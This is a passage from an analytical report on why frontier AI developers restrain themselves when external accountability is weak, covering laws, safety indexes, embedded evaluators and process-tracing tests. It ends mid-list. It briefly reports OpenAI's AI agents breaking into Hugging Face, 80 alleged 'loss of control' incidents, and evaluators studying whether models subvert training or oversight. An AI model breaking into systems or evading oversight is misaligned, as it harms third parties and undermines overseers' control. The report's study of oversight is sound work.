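# Why AI developers restrain themselves when outside oversight is weak, and how to test the explanations

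## What has to be explained

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes restrain themselves when no law, court or regulator requires it. They delay a model, keep a product from the public, publish the risks of their own technology or turn down a contract. The reason matters to anyone who has to judge whether they will do it again, including investors, journalists, the companies' own employees and officials who draft rules.

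In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to bring the model's behaviour closer to human values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, and it earns no sales revenue from a model that customers cannot buy. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a sizeable part of a lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's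 steps voluntary and unilateral, and wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead many times before.

It is hard to see at first why a company in a close race would do this. It is also hard to say how much the delay cost. Anthropic had just gone public, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that the share price rose 8% around the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but it makes it unclear whether investors saw the delay as a sacrifice.

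### Restraint and external accountability

In this report, restraint means giving up speed, revenue, capability or something else of value to reduce harm to others when no rule requires it. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and probably lost sales. But it was following a directive from the Trump administration, as Mint's *Did Dario Amodei's own AI warnings hand US Govt the justification* reports, so this was compliance rather than restraint.

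Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 does qualify. The Pentagon wanted a contract clause that allowed any lawful use of Claude. *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Amodei refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, although officials had threatened to end the contract and label the company a security risk. In this case, the government was pushing for less restraint.

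Here, "to reduce harm" refers to a company's stated purpose or to the evident effect of its act. If the phrase referred to the company's true motive, the definition would exclude acts of caution performed for publicity, which would prejudge a question that evidence has to settle.

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Legislators tend to define the term by computing power because they need something they can measure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

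External accountability is the power of an outside body to demand an account of a company's conduct, check that account and impose a penalty. The idea goes back to the political scientist Mark Bovens. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) restates his three conditions as information (outsiders can observe the conduct), debate (a competent body can make the company justify itself) and judgment (that body can impose consequences). Listing the check separately is useful for AI because a developer can publish a long account of its safety work that outsiders lack the access to test.

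American regulation of medical devices shows roughly what the full set looks like. Rost rates its accountability as strong because the Food and Drug Administration reviews a device before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of adverse events, and can issue recalls or withdraw authorisation. For the most capable AI systems, Rost finds that the mechanism in operation is the developers' own voluntary commitments. Rost says these are one analyst's ratings, but a much larger group reached a similar view of the field. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

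### What outsiders can compel in December 2026

The table sets out the main legal powers over frontier developers in Europe and the United States, divided into the three parts of accountability.

| Authority | Start date | Demand an account | Check it | Penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Yes: the Commission can request documents and information | Yes: it can run its own evaluations of a model | Yes: fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; it can also order a model off the market |
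| California: SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Yes: published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports to the state | Weak: no duty to admit outside auditors | Yes: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | From that date: published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | In part: a new state office will assess developers | From that date: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
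| United States, federal | No statute | No standing duty | No standing power | No standing penalty |

Only the European Union has all three parts on paper. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and the Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, so any record of their use is short. Illinois, the third American state to consider, has a frontier-model law whose start date and penalties are best taken from the statute. The statute will also show whether the law requires outside audits, which matters because the check is the part that California's law mostly lacks.

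California's statute also makes restraint harder to distinguish from compliance. A large developer must publish a safety framework (its own policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models), and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. A promise that a company once made voluntarily can thus become enforceable, but how much of it does depends on which document the law covers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi reports a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with nothing binding on models it uses internally. If California can enforce only the weaker document, anything the company does beyond it is still voluntary.

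Ordinary law fills some of the gap. In September 2026 California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena was part of an inquiry into incidents that included a July break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attorney general sued the company in November. A subpoena can force a company to explain what happened, but it usually comes after something has gone wrong.

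No binding federal regime governs frontier models. States are legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

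The FRONTIER Act would change the last row of the table. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other, and Democrats take over both chambers in January.

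A developer can face a strong government even when accountability is weak. The June directive took two products away from foreign customers, and after Amodei's refusal in February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But neither step rested on a standing system of reports and checks, and the second punished a company for holding back.

### Six explanations

Six kinds of explanation compete for cases like the November delay.

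- Competition usually pushes developers to cut safeguards, because each fears falling behind (a race to the bottom). It leaves room for restraint when a company has a comfortable lead or expects its rivals to slow down too. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not exploit it.
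- Reputation matters if customers and investors reward a careful company or desert a careless one. Within a day of the Pentagon's deadline, Spider's Web reports, Americans were uninstalling ChatGPT at three times the usual rate, and Claude reached first place in the App Store.
- The threat of law can make a modest sacrifice today cheaper than a strict statute or a lawsuit later.
- Staff and professional norms work through people who are hard to replace. Engineers can quit, decline a job offer or hold colleagues to the standards of their occupation.
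- Leaders' convictions are the explanation that the leaders themselves tend to give. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".
- Concealed motives differ from the stated ones, whether someone hides them on purpose or fails to admit them to himself. A warning about a dangerous model can double as an advertisement for a powerful one. Amodei acknowledges that his safety advocacy has drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to bend the rules to his company's advantage.

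Several of these can act at once, and they can feed each other. Amodei's account of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy safeguards because somebody rewards them, is an example. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to let the companies they turned down know it. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If that is accurate, a leader's conviction produced the practice at the first company, while competition for staff spread it to the others. Asking for the one true cause of the practice would miss how it travelled. (It is also the account of a chief executive describing his own strategy, and a recruit who wants to please a new employer has a reason to cite the practice.)

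What leads a company to make a decision may also differ from what leads it to stick with that decision. Claude gained customers after the Pentagon dispute, which can explain Amodei's earlier refusal only if he expected it. But the new customers could help explain why the company holds to the refusal later, once it has users who would notice a reversal.

### Why the cause matters

Suppose two developers each hold back a finished model for two months. One can wait because its nearest rival is half a year behind, and the other waits because its best engineers would otherwise leave. Nobody could tell the two apart from the delay alone, but they will behave differently later. The first company's restraint ends when the rival catches up, while the second's can outlast any lead and ends when the engineers lose their bargaining power. To predict how long the restraint will last, an official should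 watch the gap between models in the first case and the labour market in the second.

Something like the first ending has already happened. From 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. In February 2026 the company largely removed that commitment. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* quotes the chief scientist's explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". We would expect this if the company's restraint depended on the state of the race, though a company that wanted to drop the promise for other reasons might give the same explanation. Nine months later, Anthropic did delay training on its own, either because its position in the race had become more comfortable or for some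 other reason.

The second ending is more speculative. According to thezvi's summary of Calvin's list, Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. If models take over more of the work that only a few researchers could do, those researchers' threats to resign may have less effect. Any restraint that depends on such threats would then weaken, even if the researchers' views stayed the same.

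### The view that there is little to explain

Some critics would object to the whole inquiry because they think developers do not behave well and a few high-profile delays distract from what the companies do the rest of the time. The Just Security contributor, a founding member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, writes that companies enforce their own rules "when convenient". Calvin's list also includes $500 billion in computing deals and a draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. Spider's Web notes that when Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, Claude had already been running in American military intelligence networks for a year and a half. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over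 safety". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

This is a serious objection, and it may well be right about how developers behave on average. Only a count can show whether they keep more promises than they break. But the critics' evidence does not refute the cases in which developers did restrain themselves at a cost. thezvi, who is critical of the industry's safety standards, accepts that the choices Amodei lists, including delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, came at substantial cost. He later judges, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into its choices in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

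An explanation has to account for uneven conduct, not only good behaviour. The last week of February 2026 is a fair example. Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its safety policy on February 25, by Just Security's dating, and refused the Pentagon on February 27. The same people ran the company on both days, so neither good character nor cynicism alone easily explains both decisions.

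## Establishing what a developer did

Before asking why Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026, an investigator should record exactly what the company refused. Otherwise the investigator could easily end up explaining the refusal that the headlines suggested, when the actual one was smaller. The record has five parts.

1. State the promise or the expectation. Here it was Amodei's two red lines, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Where a company has promised nothing, the expectation can come from its rivals' usual practice or from a law that applies elsewhere.
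2. Find out what the company did, if possible from contracts, dates and technical records and not only from its announcement. Anthropic declined the Pentagon's clause and lost the contract.
3. Name the baseline, meaning what a rival that cared only about profit would have done in the same position. Such a rival would probably have signed.
4. Estimate the cost. New customers may have offset part of the lost contract and the supply-chain label, so the net cost is uncertain.
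5. Record what the company exempted. The two lines left room for a great deal of military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of developers' safety practices, describes Amodei's answer about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision.

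The last entry narrows what needs explaining. Anthropic refused two particular uses, rather than refusing to help the military at all, and it lost a contract as a result.

The baseline is the hardest entry to fill in because nobody can observe it. We have some indirect evidence for the Pentagon dispute. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, so the commercial pull was evidently strong. If a company that cared only about profit would have acted the same way, there is no restraint to explain. Most published assessments of developers record promises and, to some extent, acts, but leave the baseline blank.

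### Scoring the promises of 2023

The most detailed count of kept promises covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on whether public documents showed them keeping the commitments.

The commitments cover adversarial testing of models (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House's text gives no criteria for judging whether a commitment has been met, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. The commitment on model weights,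 for example, became three indicators, covering cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and a rule limiting access to staff who need it.

A company earned a point if its own published documents, gathered up to December 31, 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to vague wording. For instance, "protect children" doesn't specify what a company must do.

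The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple came last at 13.3%, though it signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, but the paper contains two averages for it, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. They differ because Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, is listed in the text among 11 signatories that scored zero but has full marks on all three indicators in the charts. A zero for Palantir produces an average of 16.7%, and full marks produce 22.9%. The lower figure fits the text's statement that no company received full marks, but the overall average of 53.3% is correct only with the higher one. The finding that companies did worst in this area holds with either average, since at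 least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher on average (69.0%) than the eight that signed that September (44.6%). Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better, rather than because those companies were more conscientious. Their data seem to me to support this reading. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, and those six had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average of the later group. This is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early meant little in itself.

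Companies also earned some of the points without giving anything up. Fourteen received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. All 16 met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which any company selling a product would want to do anyway. The study therefore establishes which promises companies could show they had kept, but not what they would have done without promising. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish reports that would help to answer that question.

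### Grading frameworks and companies

Since 2023 the more important promises have moved into the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates risk management, and borrowed their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They applied 65 weighted criteria in four areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions.

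Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in a young field. Nuclear operators, by comparison, had decades to write their rules. The study's "peer ceiling" is more informative. It is the score an imaginary company would get if it adopted, on every criterion, the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks. That score is 54%, three times the median. It helps set a baseline because a developer can hardly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

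The details are more useful than the totals for checking whether a company kept its commitments. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including pausing development, which makes it difficult to show that a company broke a commitment. They also leave unclear who has the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Two regular indexes try to cover more than companies' written promises. For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators for nine companies, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology and is not neutral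 about how much caution is enough, though the panel did not simply mark down the industry leaders.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower, measuring how much a company discloses about its data, computing power, models and their use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

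| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Transparency points, change from 2024 to 2025 (Wan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ to C+ | −5 |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ to C | −14 |
| Google | 77% | C to C | −6 |
| Meta | 67% | D to D+ | −29 |
| xAI | Not a signatory | D to F | First scored in 2025 |
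| Mistral | Not a signatory | First graded in 2026 | −37 |

Average transparency scores fell from 2024 to 2025, but part of the fall comes from changes in how they were measured. In 2024 the transparency team let companies submit their own reports, which companies used to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators to cover matters such as how companies acquire data and monitor use. It also had to gather the evidence itself for six companies, including Anthropic. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives the same caution about the changed criteria. Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

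The AI Safety Index changed less, keeping 35 indicators from the previous edition and adding one on serious incidents and one on military use. Its most important finding for this subject is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as dangers approached, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. I think that is right about the promises, but we need other evidence to tell whether conduct got worse at the same rate.

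### What the scores leave out

All of these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. If a company protects its model weights well but writes nothing about it, Wang and colleagues give it a zero, the same mark as a company that leaves its weights unprotected. They acknowledge this, and also that silence can be sensible, since a full description of the security measures would help someone steal the weights. The Future of Life Institute states that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. Anthropic gave better protection of model weights as one of its two reasons for delaying its next training run in November, but even if it does this work well, little of it will show up in the next set of grades.

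Palantir shows how much this can matter. Suppose it protects its weights in all three ways the commitment describes but does not disclose them. Judged on its public documents, it meets 11 of the 30 indicators (36.7%) and ties with Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI, ahead of only Apple. If the three undisclosed practices count, it meets 14 (46.7%) and rises to tenth, above Cohere. The paper's text and charts give these two totals for Palantir.

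The top of the ranking is just as fragile. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator, and Anthropic missed a point for limiting access to its weights to staff who need it. A company so worried about theft probably has such a limit. If it does, the two companies tie, unless OpenAI also has practices it wasn't credited for.

Good paperwork can also make a company's conduct look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company completed the institute's own survey. Wan and colleagues found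 that companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the scorers scored considerably higher. A high score can therefore reflect how diligently a company's staff answer questionnaires. IBM scored 95 for transparency but, in the White House study, zero for the security of model weights, though the two scores cover different years.

I would still use the indexes, mainly to find out what a company has promised and to notice when its disclosures shrink. They are much weaker evidence that one company behaves better than another, especially when their scores differ by only a few points.

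### Evidence from inside the companies

Better evidence comes from people who can see what a company has not chosen to publish. Outside researchers sometimes get this access after an incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they at first had two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

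The investigation was valuable, but it was hurried and depended on an invitation from the company under investigation. It is also limited as evidence about restraint, because an incident shows how a company behaves when something has gone wrong, which may be quite different from how it normally behaves.

Lawsuits can reveal what a developer did without the developer's invitation. California's attorney general says that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An outsider would struggle to compile that count from public documents. But plaintiffs choose the allegations in a complaint to help them win, so the 80 incidents should be recorded as allegations until a court or the underlying documents confirm them.

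A newer kind of source is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works within the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who control them, argued for this arrangement in September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The piece points out that outsiders have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, which testing the model alone can't reveal.

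On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four such assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training.

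OpenAI has considerable control over what outside assessors see. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the research team and chooses which employees the team can interview. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI itself says METR's assignment is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October.

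If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

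These restrictions limit what assessors can learn about motive. An engineer who thinks that managers delayed a model for commercial reasons is unlikely to tell an assessor while the company is listening. The programme will therefore probably produce better evidence of what models did than of why executives made their decisions.

The right to publish matters as much as access. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work, which helps readers tell whether a report omits a subject because the assessors found nothing or because they could not look. Transluce says it will share its independent insights with the public as well as the company. Goodfire will publish too, but ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire is helping the company debug its training runs, which is closer to a supplier's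 job than an auditor's.

Anyone who relies on these reports should also find out who pays for each assessment, because an assessor that needs a developer's business has a reason to be lenient. The Future of Life Institute now asks developers about their evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence, and it would be reasonable to copy that list. Even an unpaid assessor has a reason to be lenient, because it needs the developer's permission to assess it again.

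How the programme is recorded depends on which promise the record starts with. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The company also promised independent assessments of its safety controls when it signed the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a thezvi newsletter post, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the November agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's pledge. He also welcomes them because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let any evaluators in.

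The baseline for judging a developer's restraint is already changing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4 the White House's Superintelligence Force had set a deadline of December 31 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor in November was therefore a somewhat stronger sign of restraint than hiring one in late December, when a developer is doing what the White House has asked of the whole industry.

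### Common errors

When studying restraint, it is safer to list the cases before looking at the outcomes. The list might include every major model a company released in a given year, or every date on which one of its promises fell due. People tend to start instead with cases that made news, which are mostly ones that companies announced and commentators praised. Those cases will make almost any developer look principled, and a sample of scandals will do the reverse. The White House study scored every company on every indicator, and its 480 scores include many zeros that would not have made news.

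Another error is to count a promise as an act. Someone who compiled a table of restraint in October 2026 might well have entered "OpenAI gives evaluators employee-like access", since Altman had said so and the press had reported it. Six weeks later the entry would have been wrong. Scores for safety frameworks invite the same mistake, because a detailed promise to assess risks earns a high mark before the company has assessed anything. (Researchers who study organisations call a lasting gap between policy and practice decoupling.)

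Quiet revisions are harder to catch. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without publishing a change log or a justification, so outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. When Anthropic openly rewrote its policy in February, critics noticed within days, but a company that changes "will pause" to "may consider pausing" in the fourth revision of a long document may attract no attention. If it later carries on without a pause, anyone who reads only the current version will conclude that the company kept its promise. An investigator therefore needs dated copies of each policy. Each decision should be judged against the version in force when the company made it, and every later change should be recorded as a separate act.

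## Deriving tests that tell the explanations apart

Even a complete, dated record of a delay usually fits nearly every explanation of it. Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, finishes a model in March, finds that users can trick it into helping them break into computers, and releases it on June 10. Larkfield says it needed the time to fix the flaw, which may be true. But its nearest rival may also have been half a year behind, so it risked little by waiting. Its managers may have feared that a scandal would drive customers away or help a pending bill pass the state senate. Its engineers may have threatened to resign. Its chief executive may have thought it wrong to release a dangerous product. Or Larkfield may have lacked the chips to run the model for customers, and cited safety because it sounded better than a shortage.

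More detail about the delay may not show what caused it, because the possible causes tend to occur together. Jacobs (2013) gives the example of the US Congress. Members who take conservative positions on social issues are more likely to hold conservative views, but also to represent conservative districts. They would therefore vote the same way whether they acted from conviction or to win re-election. Something similar probably happens at AI developers. A company that talks about safety attracts cautious staff, customers and investors, and its directors will tend to pick a chief executive who agrees with them. The decision she believes is right will then usually also serve the company's interests.

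A useful test needs a circumstance in which the explanations predict different conduct.

### Seven circumstances

Fear for reputation can explain restraint only if managers expected outsiders to find out about it, whether or not anyone did. If Larkfield spends a month testing a model that it will use only internally and never plans to mention, customers cannot reward it for the testing. Staff can often see what outsiders cannot, though, so hidden restraint does not show whether a leader acted from conviction or under pressure from employees.

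Restraint that requires little sacrifice is poor evidence for any motive. In *Process Tracing*, Bennett and Checkel treat words and acts as more reliable signs of what people want when anyone who wanted something else would lose a lot by them. One of their examples is David Laitin's research on Russian speakers in the former Soviet republics. Parents had to choose between schooling their children in Russian, which preserved their heritage, and in the local language, which improved the children's job prospects. They had to give up one benefit for the other, so their choice revealed which they valued more. For companies, the size of the financial cost can also help test a motive. If the delay costs Larkfield $200 million and the worst plausible loss of customers would cost it $50 million, fear of losing customers cannot by itself explain the delay.

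If restraint depends on competition, it should end when a developer's lead shrinks. But some executives believe the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead. They will also shorten their tests when a rival catches up, so their conduct will look the same from outside.

If developers restrain themselves because of the threat of law, their restraint should grow as a bill advances and weaken after it fails. It should also be strongest in the places and products that the law would cover.

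Another test compares how a company handles risks to customers and risks to strangers. A customer whose data leaks can take her business elsewhere, while a hospital attacked with the model's help may never have bought anything from Larkfield. A company that works hard to prevent leaks but neglects such attacks is probably trying to keep its customers. The test is weaker where strangers can sue or attract press attention, because harming them can then hurt the company too.

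Staff have more bargaining power when they can easily find other jobs, so comparing a hiring boom with a slump is a good test of that explanation. It is a weaker test of professional norms, because engineers who hold themselves to a standard may keep to it even when no other jobs are available.

The table shows what each of the six explanations predicts for these circumstances and for what managers say in private. "Concealed motive" is too vague to predict anything until someone names the motive, so the last column assumes that Larkfield was hiding a shortage of chips. The predictions would be different for a company that held back for publicity, since it would gain nothing from a delay nobody saw.

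| Circumstance | Competition | Reputation | Threat of law | Staff and professional norms | Leaders' convictions | Concealed motive (chip shortage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot see the restraint | Continues if the lead is comfortable | Fades | Fades, unless officials could obtain the records later | Continues if staff can see it | Continues | Delay continues, but without talk of safety |
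| Restraint becomes more expensive | Ends early | Ends when it costs more than the business at risk | Ends when it costs more than the expected law or penalty | Ends when it costs more than losing the staff | Continues longest | Delay lasts until the chips arrive |
| The lead over rivals shrinks | Weakens | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change, unless leaders think staying ahead is safer | No change |
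| A law or lawsuit looms | Little change, unless it would bind rivals too | Little change | Grows, then weakens if the threat passes | Little change | Little change | No change |
| Strangers, not customers, are at risk | No difference | Weaker | No difference if strangers can sue or lawmakers care | No difference if professional standards protect them | No difference | No difference |
| Key staff could easily leave | Little change | Little change | Little change | Grows | Little change | No change |
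| Managers talk in private | About rivals' release dates | About customers and headlines | About bills, lawyers and penalties | About resignations and standards | About the harm itself | About chips |

An investigator usually has to combine rows to identify the cause, because four of them give the same prediction for two or more explanations and the others depend on things that are hard to establish, such as how much business was at risk or what managers said in private. Restraint that is both expensive and hidden is evidence against reputation as the cause and, if officials could never obtain the records, against the threat of law. If the restraint also continues through a hiring slump, staff pressure becomes less likely and conviction more likely. The "little change" cells are predictions too. If Larkfield doubles its testing in the month a bill advances, conviction alone explains the increase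 poorly. An investigator does best to write down the predictions before learning the outcome, because almost any result looks predictable afterwards.

### What people say in private

Private conversations seem to offer the most direct evidence of motive, and Jacobs gives reasons to prefer them to public statements. Politicians have an incentive to exaggerate their concern for good policy and hide their self-interest, both when they decide and later in their memoirs, so their public statements bias the evidence towards the flattering explanation. An executive explaining a delay to journalists has much the same incentive. People who share a goal have more reason to be candid in a closed meeting, because they need good arguments to reach a good decision.

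What people leave out of a discussion can also be evidence. Jacobs studied how German officials designed the world's first public pension scheme, which began in 1889. They discussed it at length as a kind of insurance, but the records contain no discussion of whether later governments might raid the fund. Political misappropriation wiped it out within 30 years. Jacobs takes the omission as evidence that thinking of pensions as insurance shaped what the officials noticed, because the transcripts were fairly complete and some participants would have strengthened their case by raising the danger.

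The same conditions apply to a developer. If Larkfield kept full minutes of its release meetings and they never mention the flaw, that is strong evidence against its stated reason. The omission is only weak evidence if its managers settled the matter by telephone.

O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why did they do that?*, disputes the usual preference for private evidence, arguing that private settings do not systematically reveal people's true reasons. Jacobs concedes part of this, noting that even in private people choose arguments that will win over their colleagues, and that participants may decide which records survive. A Larkfield manager who wants a delay for commercial reasons might talk about safety because the engineers in the room care about it.

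People may also be sincere and still wrong about why they acted. The blogger bshlgrs argues that incentives can guide people who never consciously calculate, because people repeat what earned them rewards, imitate successful colleagues and rise in organisations if they are good at following incentives. An executive could therefore write truthfully in her diary about her worries without revealing why those worries, and not others, led to a delay. Private records are still useful because they can establish what managers knew and when.

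### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing explains a single case by looking for the traces that each possible cause should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests that build on the work of the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. Suppose the question is whether the senate bill caused Larkfield's delay.

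- A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. Larkfield hired a lobbyist in February. A company that feared the bill would do that, but so would many companies that didn't.
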